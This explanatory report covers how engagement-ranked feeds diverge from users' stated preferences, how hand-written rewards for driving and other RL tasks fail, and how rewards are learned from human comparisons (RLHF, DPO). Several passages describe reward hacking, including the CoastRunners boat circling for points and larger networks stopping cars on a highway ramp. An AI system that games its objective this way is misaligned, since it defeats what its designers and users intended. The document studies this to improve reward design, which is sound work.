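Each participant installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets in their engagement-ranked feed while an overlay kept them from reading the tweets early. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the participant followed. Participants then reviewed all the tweets in random order. For each one, they rated the emotions the author expressed and the emotions they felt themselves, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it. For political tweets, they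 also rated how partisan the tweet was, whether it showed hostility to a political group, and whether it made them feel better or worse about each side.

People may see angry tweets simply because they follow angry accounts, so the chronological feed serves as a baseline. If the engagement feed is angrier than the latest posts from those same accounts, the ranking has added to the anger. The table gives the difference between the two feeds in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much ratings varied within the chronological feed.

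| Outcome | Engagement feed compared with chronological feed (SD) |
|---|---|
| Author's anger | +0.47 |
| Author's anxiety | +0.23 |
| Author's sadness | +0.22 |
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 |
| Hostility to a political group | +0.24 |
| Reader's anger | +0.27 |
| Reader's anxiety | +0.12 |
| Reader's sadness | +0.09 |
| Reader's happiness | +0.12 |
| Reader's view of their own side | +0.08 |
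| Reader's view of the other side | −0.17 |
| Reader wants such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 |

If ratings followed a bell curve, a difference of 0.47 SD would mean that the average tweet in the engagement feed expressed more anger than 68 per cent of tweets in the chronological one. On how much readers wanted to see the tweets, the average engagement-feed tweet would rank above 52 per cent of chronological tweets overall, but above only 43 per cent when the comparison is limited to political tweets. Among political tweets, the difference was 0.75 SD in expressed anger and 0.37 SD in readers' own anger.

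Milli and colleagues registered their hypotheses and analysis before collecting the data. They tested 26 outcomes, and every significant result survived a correction for the number of tests. GPT-4's separate ratings of the tweets' content showed the same overall pattern. One hypothesis failed. The researchers had expected the engagement feed to leave readers happier and less angry, sad or anxious, because platforms test whether their rankings bring users back, but readers felt more of all four emotions.

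Users in the audit said they slightly preferred engagement ranking overall, but they wanted political tweets less when the algorithm had chosen them. Twitter's own randomised experiments had found that the engagement feed increased time on the platform, even though it showed users political tweets they would rather have seen less of.

The sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in a 2020 national survey, and answering questions about some twenty tweets is tiring. The measured differences are also probably too small, because the algorithm already influences the chronological feed. People tend to follow accounts that the algorithm has shown them, and people who post learn to write what it promotes.

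### A feed ranked by stated preference

Milli and colleagues also simulated a feed that gave people what they said they wanted. They scored each of a participant's roughly twenty tweets 1 if the participant wanted to see more like it, 0 if indifferent and −1 if not. They then kept the ten highest-scoring tweets, breaking ties at random. This feed does well on stated preference by construction, so its other effects are more interesting.

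The simulated feed contained less anger, sadness and anxiety than the engagement feed, and more happiness. It was also less partisan and less hostile. But nearly all of the drop in partisanship came from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents, and nearly all of the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about equally common in both feeds. The two feeds did not differ significantly in their effect on how readers felt about either side.

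This tilt is evidence against the idea that divisive feeds result only from impulse, because people still chose their own side when asked to reflect. Milli and colleagues contrast it with a Facebook study by Agan and colleagues, who defined groups by race or religion and found that ranking by stated preference reduced the share of content from the user's own group. One explanation is that many people endorse their political loyalties on reflection, but not their racial or religious biases.

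The three-point scale produced many ties, and breaking them in favour of less hostile tweets removed much of the tilt. Hostile content fell sharply, with no increase in exposure to the reader's own side. However, the simulation had only about twenty tweets to choose from, and engagement ranking had picked half of them. Readers might welcome civil posts from the other side if the pool contained more of them. Ratings of single tweets also can't establish lasting effects on political polarisation.

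### The platform since 2023

These figures describe Twitter in February 2023. In the weights the company released the following month, a like counted as half a retweet and a reply as 27 retweets, according to CSMaP's *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, an analysis from New York University. A reply that the tweet's author answered counted as 75 retweets. A plain reply was therefore worth 54 likes, compared with about 10 under the August 2026 weights. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm* notes that platforms change such weights often and that Twitter had already updated its published file once.

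The model that makes the predictions is also new. Hutchinson (2026) reported in *X boosts the posts of users' mutuals* that X began to favour posts from mutual followers in July 2026. In November, X added labels for posts that push people to reply, share or click. X says that predicted replies to a post with the reply label no longer count towards its rank, although Mick could not confirm from the public code that this rule is active.

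Reply bait is what one would expect from a formula that gives replies so much weight. These changes may have reduced the anger in the feed since 2023, but the problem has not clearly gone away. A newer study found that X's algorithm prioritises ragebait, with a disproportionate effect on Democrats (Bonk, 2026, *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats*). That report dates from August, so it can't show the effect of the labels.

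### Coins, clicks and an imaginary reader

In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) examined how people explain the difference between what they click and what they want. They surveyed and interviewed 20 Americans aged 19 to 24 in late 2024.

In the survey, participants had one minute to scroll through eight Facebook posts and react as they normally would. They then divided ten coins among eight other posts of the same kinds, giving more coins to the kinds they wanted in an ideal feed. They engaged with posts from unreliable and reliable sources about equally, but gave significantly more coins to those from reliable sources. One participant said that after liking a single conspiracy post, they saw a great many similar posts.

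The study can't show how common this gap is, because Kim and colleagues excluded the four people who didn't have one. They considered the gap well established and wanted to learn how people made sense of it. Of the 38 people who passed the other checks, 34 had a gap, but the definition was broad. Participants qualified if they engaged with low-quality news and then gave that category one coin or none. An even split would give each post 1.25 coins, so a participant who gave one coin was not clearly rejecting low-quality news.

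In the interviews, participants chose one of three imaginary young people and built a news feed for that person from 15 posts. They then compared it with a feed that ranked the same posts by their engagement on Facebook. Participants' feeds resembled the engagement feed even less than random selections did, and had more trustworthy sources near the top. Eleven participants mentioned accuracy as a value for the feed, and five mentioned entertainment. Most participants preferred their own feed, and several found the engagement feed divisive or stressful.

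Four participants produced something close to the engagement ranking. Two did so deliberately, ranking posts as a company would if it wanted to keep people on its site. The other two wanted an educational and trustworthy feed but didn't know which sources were reliable, and ended up choosing attention-grabbing posts. Asking people directly is therefore limited, since someone may want accurate news and still be unable to pick it out.

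Unlike the simulated Twitter feed, participants' feeds mixed left-leaning and right-leaning sources about as much as the engagement feed did. Kim and colleagues take this as a sign that ranking by stated preference need not create echo chambers. But the two results may differ because people are more willing to recommend the other side's news than to read it themselves. The Twitter users said what they themselves wanted to see, while Kim and colleagues' participants decided what would be good for someone else.

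### The case for trusting behaviour

Returning to a feed by choice shows at most that the feed is no worse than staying away. People who dislike a feed can leave, and Twitter users in 2023 could also switch to the chronological one. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, someone who visits by choice must expect to gain at least as much as they give up, but a user who sees 10 items for a value of zero also meets this condition. Even the conclusion that the feed is no worse than staying away may not hold, because Kleinberg and colleagues cite experiments in which people induced to stay off social media didn't appear less happy, and some appeared happier.

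*Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (Uğurel and Yabe, 2026) describes better evidence that personalisation helps, from a large field experiment by Donnelly and colleagues. Personalised rankings produced substantially more consumer surplus, the benefit to buyers beyond the price they pay, than showing everyone the bestsellers, although some people gained much more than others. Bestseller order is presumably harder to beat than random order. But economists usually infer consumer surplus from what people buy, so this measure also rests on revealed preference. Kim and colleagues' comparison is not evidence against personalisation, because their engagement feed was the same for everyone. In the Twitter audit, personalised ranking had an advantage of only 0.06 SD in stated preference over recent posts from accounts the user had chosen.

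Defenders of behavioural data can also point out that surveys have errors too. People get tired, give answers that make them look good, and face no consequences for claiming to want documentaries they will never watch. Kim and colleagues used imaginary readers partly to reduce the pressure to look good, and one of their participants said that people's political mood can change from day to day. Ranking systems trained on surveys can inherit such errors. Behaviour is also far more plentiful than survey answers or presses of a "do not recommend" button, as Milli and colleagues note. These points don't show that behaviour is the more accurate guide. A gap between what people say and what they do is evidence that at least one of them is misleading, but neither study can measure how much of the gap comes from the survey. Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the reflective self's preferences are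 the real ones.

Perhaps the strongest defence is that operators can measure whether people return over weeks or months instead of how long they stay. The two-self model partly supports this, because the impulsive self can prolong a session but the reflective self decides whether to start one. If the value of the user's alternatives varied from day to day, a more valuable feed would be worth opening on more days, so return visits would provide evidence of the feed's value that session length doesn't. Milli and colleagues mention a recommender by Agarwal and colleagues that uses the timing of return visits in this way.

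The audit is a reason for caution, because readers still felt angrier after using the feed of a platform that tests for retention. Momentary anger doesn't prove that a feed is bad, since people may accept some of it to follow the news. More seriously, return visits can change too late. If the value of the alternatives is constant, the user in the two-self model keeps returning while the value of a session falls from 5 to almost nothing, and then quits. An operator who watched only return visits would see no change until that user had left.

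## How hand-written rewards fail in driving and other autonomous tasks

Engineers who train a car or a robot in a simulator usually write the reward function by hand. They could in principle reward anything the simulator can compute, whereas the operator of a feed can use only the behaviour it can record. Hand-written rewards still go wrong, often in ways that look obvious afterwards.

In the boat-racing video game CoastRunners, players score points for hitting targets along the course, not for progress around it. Researchers trained a system to raise the score, assuming that a high score would mean finishing the race. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes how the system found a lagoon where the boat could turn in a large circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. The boat kept catching fire, crashing into other boats and going the wrong way,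 but it scored 20 per cent more on average than human players. Researchers call it reward hacking when a system scores well on the specified objective in a way its designers did not want. Knox and colleagues consider the term unfair because the system has correctly optimised the flawed function that people gave it.

### Why a drive is hard to score

Anyone who knows CoastRunners can say what its score leaves out, but Knox and colleagues count at least eight kinds of outcome that a driving reward has to cover, from collisions to the passenger's experience. Even the simple ones are hard to define. Suppose a designer measures progress as the share of the route covered. A taxi that always stops halfway and a taxi that cancels half its trips but completes the rest both average 50 per cent, yet Knox and colleagues would certainly prefer the one that cancels. How much an early drop-off matters also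 depends on whether the passenger is going to the pharmacy for urgent medicine or a snack.

The designer then has to add these outcomes together, although they come in different units. Breaking a traffic law, for example, may lead to a fine, a day in court or time in prison. The total should also reflect the interests of passengers, manufacturers, regulators, cyclists and residents, who disagree about how much each outcome should count.

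Much of what makes a drive good or bad also becomes clear only at the end, when the algorithm has to determine which of thousands of small actions were responsible. This tempts designers to reward intermediate steps, as the makers of CoastRunners did.

There is also no agreed way to test the finished reward function. Knox and colleagues found no research on how to measure whether a reward function matches the interests of the people affected. Designers typically train a car, watch it drive and consider what in the reward might explain its faults. But bad driving can come from the reward or from the algorithm, and watching the car doesn't show which one caused it.

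### Eight checks and nineteen papers

Knox and colleagues propose eight checks that designers can apply to the reward function itself. They tried the checks on 19 papers about reinforcement learning for driving, in which a system learns by trial and error to increase its return. The 19 included every such paper they could find at the leading robotics and machine-learning venues. They studied ten of the papers in detail, mostly by writing to the researchers. In their final version, failing any of the first five checks reveals a flaw, and failing any of the last three is a warning.

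| Check | Sign of trouble | Driving papers that showed it |
|---|---|---|
| Reward shaping | The reward pays for a way of driving instead of an outcome | 13 of 19, arguably 15 |
| Preference order | The reward ranks two drives in the opposite order to almost everyone | 7 of 9 |
| Risk tolerance | The reward accepts more crashes than people would | 9 of 9 |
| Loopholes | The trained system keeps doing something undesirable that pays | 1 mild case |
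| Missing attributes | Something people care about has no term | 10 of 10 |
| Redundant attributes | Two terms measure the same outcome | No count |
| Trial-and-error design | Designers adjust the reward until the system behaves well | 8 of 8 whose authors described their process |
| Incomplete description | The paper leaves out part of the problem, such as the discount factor | 9 of 10 |

The counts of missing attributes depend on which attributes belong on the list, and Knox and colleagues call that choice highly subjective. The crash results are less subjective because they come from arithmetic.

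### Bonuses for how to drive

Reward shaping means adding rewards for behaviour that usually leads to a good outcome. In CoastRunners, the targets provided this extra reward, and Google DeepMind (2020) explains that the boat circled because the reward changed which policy was best. The driving papers rewarded cars for staying near the centre of the lane, overtaking, keeping their distance, steering straight and not changing lanes. Each behaviour is usually good, but a penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving over to give an unpredictable pedestrian more room. In one paper, which used a racing game, the researchers reported that their cars took poor lines partly because the reward kept them in the centre of the track.

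Knox and colleagues argue that a penalty for fuel use does not cause such trouble, because fuel is something people really do pay for. The penalty might discourage a car from accelerating out of danger, but if the weights are right, the penalty for a crash far outweighs it, and a trade between fuel and safety can leave everyone better off. Staying in the centre of the lane is different because nobody values it for its own sake, so a car that gives up something else to stay there has made a bad trade.

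One safe way to give hints is to assign each situation a number, such as how far along the course the boat is, and add the change in that number to the reward at each step. The boat would then lose on one side of its circle what it gained on the other. If every ending has the same number and there is no discounting, these bonuses add up to the same total on every trajectory from a given start, so the ranking of policies doesn't change, but the feedback arrives earlier. Of the ten papers that Knox and colleagues studied closely, eight used shaping. None of the eight explained which rewards were hints or discussed a guarantee of this kind.

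### What a crash costs

To test whether reward functions rank outcomes as people do, Knox and colleagues compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. Nearly everyone would rather leave the car parked. Of the nine reward functions described in enough detail to calculate returns, seven gave a higher return to the car that crashed.

The test for risk tolerance adds a completed trip and looks for the crash rate at which driving and staying parked earn the same. Suppose a reward function pays 1 per kilometre and deducts a penalty *P* for a crash. On a 10-kilometre trip that may end in a crash halfway, the returns are

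*G*(parked) = 0

*G*(completed) = 10

*G*(crashed) = 5 − *P*

If *p* is the chance of completing the trip, driving and parking earn the same when

0 = 10*p* + (5 − *P*)(1 − *p*)

*p* ÷ (1 − *p*) = (*P* − 5) ÷ 10

The left-hand side of the last line is the number of completed trips per crash. With *P* = 100, it is 95 ÷ 10 = 9.5. The car drives 9.5 × 10 = 95 kilometres on those trips and 5 more before the crash, so the break-even rate is one crash every 100 kilometres. Likewise, for any penalty above 5, the break-even rate is one crash every *P* kilometres. A designer who wants a car to stay parked unless it can drive 500,000 kilometres per crash therefore needs a penalty of 500,000. Few people would guess that number by comparing how bad a crash feels with the value of a kilometre of progress.

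If *P* is below 5, a crash halfway earns more than staying parked, as it did in the seven failing functions. A car trained on such a function should still finish the trip rather than crash when it can do so safely, because with *P* = 1 a completed trip earns 10 and a crash earns 4. The flaw matters when safety isn't guaranteed. In thick fog, with an even chance of crashing, driving would earn an average of 7 with *P* = 1 and −42.5 with *P* = 100, so only the higher penalty would keep the car parked.

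Knox and colleagues compared the nine break-even rates with rates of police-reported crashes in the United States. They estimated the rate for drunk 16- and 17-year-old drivers by multiplying the rate for that age group by 37. Even under the strictest of the nine reward functions, a car could crash 2,000 times as often as those drunk teenagers and still be acceptable. One of the nine functions came from the racing game, where real-world standards don't apply, and simulated crashes aren't quite equivalent to police-reported ones. These differences are unlikely to explain a factor of 2,000.

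Designers have a practical reason for low penalties, but it applies only to beginners. A car that is still learning and crashes every kilometre would lose 99 per kilometre with *P* = 100, so it might learn to stay parked and never improve. With *P* = 0.5 it would gain 0.5 per kilometre and keep practising. Knox and colleagues reply that designers could begin with a better driver, or start with a low penalty and raise it to its true value as the car improves.

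### Adjusting the reward until it works

All eight research groups that described their process had chosen some reward terms, trained a car, looked at the result and adjusted the terms or their weights. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) found that 92 per cent of 24 reinforcement-learning experts had also designed their latest reward function by trial and error. They then studied how this process affects the reward functions it produces.

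Booth and colleagues used a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. At each step, a simulated creature has a 10 per cent chance of becoming thirsty, and once thirsty it can't eat until it drinks. The true score is the number of steps, out of 200, on which it isn't hungry. A reward function for this task consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. They tried 5,196 such functions with one learning algorithm, and varied how heavily it discounted future rewards and how fast it learned.

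The same reward could work well in one setting and badly in another. Rankings of the reward functions by true score were almost unrelated across settings, with correlations between 0.04 and 0.12 on a scale where 1 means identical. Another comparison tested 107 expert-written functions with four algorithms. One function gave about 232,000 steps without hunger, out of a million, with one algorithm and 107 steps with another. A designer who tunes a reward by trial and error may therefore be fitting it to the algorithm, and a reward borrowed from a successful paper may not work with a different algorithm.

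Booth and colleagues also gave 30 people with training in reinforcement learning, mostly doctoral students, an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings. All the available algorithms could learn from the true score alone, but 97 per cent of participants added shaping. 53 per cent submitted a reward that was wrong for the task, meaning that an agent that optimised it perfectly would have fallen short of the best possible true score. Most of these errors showed up only in some layouts. 83 per cent of the rewards were valid when food and water were in neighbouring corners, but only 47 per cent were valid when they were in opposite corners. A driving reward could likewise pass every test on the roads its designers tested and fail on others.

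Most participants mistakenly rated each condition by how good it seemed, forgetting that the algorithm adds up rewards over time. One participant gave 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for hungry but not thirsty, −0.35 for thirsty but not hungry, and −1 for both. Under this reward, the best policy is to stand at the water and drink forever, even though the order of the values looks sensible. The agent reliably earns 0.3 a step at the water, but if it walks to the food it may become thirsty on the way and get −1 a step. Only 30 per cent of participants mentioned accumulation as a concern.

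Weaker evidence comes from the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid in at least the easy layouts. Of these, 68 per cent had earlier tried a reward that did better than their final choice with at least one standard algorithm. But the margin required to count as better was only 20,000 steps out of a million, and the algorithm needn't have been the one the participant was using. The study also covers only one toy task with a known true score. Driving has no such score, which probably makes mistakes harder to notice.

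### When a better optimiser finds the flaw

A flawed reward may do no harm while the system is too weak to exploit it. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) wrote nine proxy rewards for tasks in four simulators: road traffic, a pandemic, insulin dosing and the Atari game Riverraid. They trained systems on each proxy and measured how well they did on the reward it stood in for. To vary how well the systems could optimise, they mainly changed the size of the neural networks, by a factor of 100 to 10,000.

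In one traffic task, the system controlled some of the cars joining a highway. The true reward was based on short commutes, but the proxy used high average speed. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other traffic slightly, while larger ones stopped their cars on the ramp. Suppose 20 cars are on the highway and one is on the ramp. If the car on the ramp merges, all 21 travel at 25 metres per second. If it stops, the others can travel at 30, and the average speed rises to 28.6. But if the stopped car waits for an hour before it drives on, the average time for a 3-kilometre trip rises from 2 minutes to about 4.5.

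For five of the nine proxies, true reward fell as the systems improved. In four of those five, Pan and colleagues observed what they call a phase transition, an abrupt change in behaviour once the network reaches a certain size. Watching the smaller networks merge would have given little warning of it. Even good proxies could fail. In most cases proxy and true reward were clearly positively correlated, even for the systems that exploited the difference, though less so than early in training. The same happened with watch time in the ten-hour week.

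Four proxies caused no such decline. In Riverraid, Pan and colleagues rewarded a plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and larger networks also earned more of the game's real points because they survived longer. One of the five failures is debatable. Larger networks kept simulated diabetes patients safer from dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin, and the study measured the true reward by a patient's total expected costs. A patient who can afford the insulin might prefer the larger network's treatment. Because the researchers chose the proxies themselves, five out of nine isn't an estimate of how often real rewards fail.

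### Driving rewards in 2025 and 2026

The papers that Knox and colleagues reviewed date from 2020 or earlier, but later work still designs rewards in many of the same ways. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* lists deviation from the lane centre among the most common reward terms, along with collision penalties and speed control. *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a car that passengers can ask to drive fast, drive comfortably or make an emergency stop. Its designers set the values for fast driving through "empirical fine-tuning", though they made the collision penalty large so that avoiding collisions would outweigh every other objective.

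*Kinematics-Aware Latent World Models for Data-Efficient Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses a reward with four parts: distance covered along the lane, speed as a fraction of 80 kilometres an hour, a penalty for distance from the lane centre, and a final reward or penalty for finishing, crashing or leaving the road. The lane-centre penalty is reward shaping. The speed term rewards going faster at any one step, but over a whole trip it largely repeats the distance term. On an 8-kilometre trip, a car at 80 kilometres an hour receives the full speed reward for 6 minutes, and a car at 40 receives half of it for 12 minutes, so without discounting their totals are equal.

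Researchers disagree about whether hand-written rewards need more terms or fewer. *Balancing Progress and Safety* (2025) argues that the safety terms in earlier rewards are too simple for real roads. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) warns that too many terms make a reward harder to tune and give the algorithm conflicting signals. They can both be right, because adding terms to cover what a short formula leaves out also adds weights that are hard to set. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026) objects to combining the terms into a single number, because the sum loses their order of priority. It points out that rewards written by large language models have the same problem.

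Many newer driving models first learn to imitate recorded human driving and are then trained further. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) surveys the rewards used in that later stage. A common choice is the score from NAVSIM, a driving benchmark, which combines measures of collisions, staying on the drivable area, time to collision, comfort and progress. This covers more than most older rewards did. But many researchers also report their results on NAVSIM, so a system may be trained on the same score later used as evidence of its quality. In the benchmark's first version, the car plans only once and the surrounding traffic doesn't react, so the score doesn't account for how other drivers would respond to a pushy lane change.

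Yang and colleagues list three systems with results on both NAVSIM and Bench2Drive, a simulator in which, unlike in NAVSIM, traffic reacts. The systems score 94.9, 90.0 and 89.1 on NAVSIM, and succeed on 40, 31 and 58 per cent of Bench2Drive's tests. Three systems that differ in many other ways can't establish a trend, but the system with the highest NAVSIM score was not the most reliable on Bench2Drive. Yang and colleagues also report that designers usually set the weights in combined rewards by hand, and that the total may rise because the system has exploited an easy component.

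Another newer approach rewards a system for staying close to a path that a human drove. Oh (2025), in *LaViPlan*, trained a model that predicts a car's path from a camera image, with the reward

*R* = −log(1 + average error) − log(1 + final error) + format bonus

The errors are distances in the image between the predicted path and the recorded one. After this training, the average error on the easier scenes was 3.6 per cent of the image size, compared with 4.5 per cent for the best models trained by imitation alone. Researchers call such rewards verifiable because a program can compute them exactly. But closeness to the recorded path isn't necessarily the right thing to measure, because a path that strays towards a cyclist gets the same reward as one that strays equally far in the other direction.

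### How far repair by hand can go

Most of these faults can be fixed individually. A designer can run the crash test before any training, because it needs only arithmetic. To set the weights, Knox and colleagues suggest converting every outcome into money. The US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at 11.6 million dollars in 2020. If a kilometre of travel is worth a dollar, the penalty for one expected death should equal the reward for 11.6 million kilometres. Fear and inconvenience would be harder to price, but people can at least challenge an explicit price.

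People can also correct a reward as they watch the system learn. Gajcin, McCarthy and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Reward Shaping using Human Feedback for Correcting Reward Misspecification*, let a user mark bad stretches of driving and give a reason. They then train a model to recognise similar stretches and subtract a penalty for them from the reward. In their highway example, the initial reward has no penalty for changing lanes, and a simulated user objects to more than two changes in five steps. The feedback fixes this omission, but it does so by penalising a way of driving, which the shaping check is meant to catch. A car would be penalised even if it needed three quick lane changes to avoid a pile-up.

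Passing the eight checks doesn't show that a reward is good, either. Comparing two drives can expose a fault only if somebody thinks of the right pair. In Pan and colleagues' highway task, comparing a car that merges with one that stops on the ramp would have revealed the problem, but a designer who had only seen cars merge had little reason to try it. The check for loopholes relies on watching trained systems, and the smaller networks showed nothing wrong. Pan and colleagues tried to detect such changes in behaviour automatically by comparing each new policy with a trusted one. Every detector they reported scored below 60 per cent on at least one task, where guessing would score 50.

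An alternative is to leave the flaw in place and limit how far a system can exploit it. *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking* (Laidlaw, 2025) proposes increasing the proxy reward while keeping the system close to a reference behaviour. A boat that had to stay close to the way people race would not circle in a lagoon. But it might miss a better way of racing, and somebody has to supply reference behaviour that is already acceptable.

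Designers can also learn the reward from demonstrations or comparisons, or treat a hand-written reward as evidence of what they meant. Knox and colleagues argue that learned rewards need the same checks. Many methods learn only the weights and still rely on people to choose the attributes. Neural networks may avoid that step, but nobody can evaluate the reward they learn without already knowing the true one, and Knox and colleagues consider it unacceptable to trust such a reward blindly in a car. The crash test shows how a learned reward could set the penalty too low. If people compare single drives and always choose the parked car over the crashed one, their choices in the 10-kilometre example fit any penalty above 5, whether 6 or 500,000. A car trained with a penalty of 6 would accept a crash every 6 kilometres.

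## Learning a reward from comparisons of behaviour

A designer who doesn't trust a hand-written reward can ask people to demonstrate the task, score the system's attempts, or say which of two attempts is better.

### Why ask for comparisons

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function that would explain demonstrations of good behaviour. Given recordings of a skilled driver, an algorithm might search for weights on speed, comfort and distance from other cars that give the driver's choices a higher reward than the alternatives. A car trained with those weights may then drive well on roads the driver never took.

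However, many reward functions are consistent with the same recordings. Even one that gives zero for everything fits, because it makes every drive equally good, so the algorithm needs further assumptions to choose among reward functions. A common assumption is that the person does the task as well as possible, apart from random errors. If the driver took a longer route because they missed a turning, the algorithm may wrongly give scenic routes a higher reward. Demonstrations also require someone who can do the task.

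Scoring requires no such skill, but the viewer has to keep a scale in mind. Someone who gives 7 out of 10 to the first robot that stays upright may give the same performance a 4 an hour later, after watching other robots walk. A viewer comparing two clips can see both and doesn't need a scale. Christiano and colleagues found that people could give consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores, especially in robotics tasks, though they report this as an impression, without measurements.

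Comparisons can also make a reward easier to learn. Christiano and colleagues replaced the human judges with a program that knew the true reward. In the robotics tasks, a reward model trained on the program's comparisons worked much better than one trained on the exact total reward of each clip, probably because the totals varied so widely in size that they were hard to predict. In Atari video games, where the researchers kept little more than the sign of each reward, neither approach was consistently better.

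### The training loop

Christiano and colleagues' method trains a policy and a reward model side by side:

1. The policy acts in its environment, more or less at random to begin with.
2. The system cuts the recordings into clips of one to two seconds and selects pairs to show. It trains several copies of the reward model on different samples of the answers, and favours pairs on which the copies disagree.
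3. A person watches both clips and says that one is better, that they are equally good, or that they can't be compared. The system discards answers of the last kind.
4. The system refits the reward model to all the answers so far.
5. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm trains the policy to increase the reward model's score, and the new policy supplies the next clips.

These steps run in parallel, so policy training doesn't have to pause while a person answers. People took three to five seconds on average to answer each question. They answer questions often at the start and less often later, but they have to continue, because a policy trained on early comparisons alone can exploit what the reward model hasn't learned.

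People judge whole clips, but the reward model assigns a number to every step, which gives the policy much more frequent feedback. Longer clips gave the model more information per comparison but less per frame. Very short clips wasted time because people first had to work out what was happening. With single frames, the robotics tasks would have needed many more comparisons to reach the same result.

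### From choices to numbers

To turn choices into rewards, the method needs an assumption about how people choose. Christiano and colleagues used the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952 and resembles the Elo system for rating chess players. Let *R*₁ and *R*₂ be the rewards that the model predicts for two clips, each summed over the clip's steps. The probability that a person prefers the first clip is

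P(first preferred) = exp(*R*₁) ÷ (exp(*R*₁) + exp(*R*₂))

If the predicted sums are 3 and 2, the probability is 73 per cent. Only the difference matters, so sums of 103 and 102 would give the same result.

The loss for each comparison is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's actual answer:

loss = −ln P(answer given)

If the person chooses the first clip, the loss is −ln 0.73, or 0.31. If they choose the second, it is −ln 0.27, or 1.31. If they call the clips equal, the loss is the average of the two. Training adjusts the reward model to reduce the total loss over all comparisons. Choosing the second clip, the less likely choice, has about 2.7 times as much effect on the two predictions as choosing the first.

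Inconsistent answers are useful because they show how strong a preference is. If people choose the first clip 73 times out of 100, the best fit is a difference in reward of 1. If they choose it 95 times, the difference is about 2.9. But when everyone agrees, the size of the difference is hard to estimate. On the 10-kilometre trip, a model with a crash penalty of 15 already predicts that people will choose the parked car over the crashed one 99.995 per cent of the time, so no realistic number of answers could distinguish that penalty from one of 500,000.

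People also make slips, even when the right answer is obvious, so Christiano and colleagues assumed that 10 per cent of answers are random. If someone presses the wrong key on a pair whose predicted rewards differ by 10, the loss is about 3 with this adjustment. Without it, the loss is 10, which could distort the whole fit. The adjustment makes large penalties even harder to learn, because the predicted chance that someone picks the higher-reward option cannot exceed 95 per cent.

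### Robots, Atari games and a backflip

Christiano and colleagues first tested the method on tasks that already had a reward function, which they hid from the system and used only to measure the results. Most of the judges were contractors who had read a one- or two-sentence description of the task. The researchers then tried behaviours that had no reward function.

| Task | Human comparisons | Result |
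|---|---|---|
| Eight simulated robotics tasks | 700 per task | Close to training on the true reward |
| Seven Atari games | 5,500 per game | As good as the true reward or better in some games, worse in others |
| Backflips by a one-legged robot | 900 | Repeated flips with upright landings |
| A two-legged robot moving on one leg | 800 | Learned |
| Keeping level with other cars in the racing game Enduro | About 1,300 | Level for much of the time, but confused by changes of background |

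In the robotics tasks, a human comparison was 50% to 100% as useful as one from the program that knew the true reward. In most of the Atari games, training on human comparisons worked about as well as training on the program's, or slightly worse. With human comparisons, the system never got past the first level of Qbert, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing.

In two tasks, human judgement was more useful than the official reward. For Ant, a four-legged robot, the instructions asked people to prefer clips where it stood upright. The official reward also included a bonus for standing upright, but people's judgements worked better. In Enduro, a system that explores at random rarely overtakes another car, so it seldom learns that overtaking is rewarded. People gave it credit for getting closer to overtaking. Both are cases of reward shaping, which caused trouble in hand-written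 driving rewards, but here the shaping came from people watching the behaviour it produced.

The researchers estimated that 5,000 comparisons for an Atari game would take about five hours and cost only 36 dollars at the US minimum wage, compared with about 25 dollars for computing. However, each result with human judges comes from a single run, and one of the researchers judged the comparisons for two of the robotics tasks.

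The tests with hidden rewards show only that an agent can learn an objective from comparisons when somebody has already written that objective down. The backflip is closer to the purpose of preference learning, but the researchers gave the feedback themselves and judged success by eye.

### From video clips to written answers

The best-known use of the method is in language models, the systems behind chatbots. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe the usual procedure, which they trace to work by Ziegler and colleagues. Engineers first train the model to imitate good answers. This version, called the reference policy, then writes two answers to the same prompt, and a person picks the better one. A reward model learns from these choices with the Bradley–Terry formula. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model to maximise the average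 of

*r*(*x*, *y*) − β × (distance from the reference policy)

Here *x* is the prompt, *y* the answer and *r* the learned reward. The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new model's answers and the reference policy's, and β sets how heavily it is penalised. This penalty keeps the new model's answers similar to those the reward model learned from, and stops the new model from giving the same high-scoring answer every time.

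Learning a reward from comparisons is simpler in some ways for answers to a prompt than for clips of a robot. Both answers start from the same prompt, the person sees each in full, and the reward model scores each as a whole. The robot's clips usually start in different situations and stop mid-action.

For mathematics and programming, engineers can now often replace human judgement with a program that checks the answer. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2026) points out that many other tasks, such as customer service and teaching, have no reliable checker and still depend on human feedback. Robotics researchers also still use clip comparisons. *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps the summed rewards and the Bradley–Terry formula, but also asks people to label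 the reasons for their choice.

### Training the policy directly

Running the full procedure means training several large networks and generating new answers throughout. Rafailov and colleagues found a way to skip the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. Their method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), relies on a known result about the objective above. For any reward function *r*, the policy that maximises it is

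π(*y* | *x*) = π_ref(*y* | *x*) × exp(*r*(*x*, *y*) ÷ β) ÷ *Z*(*x*)

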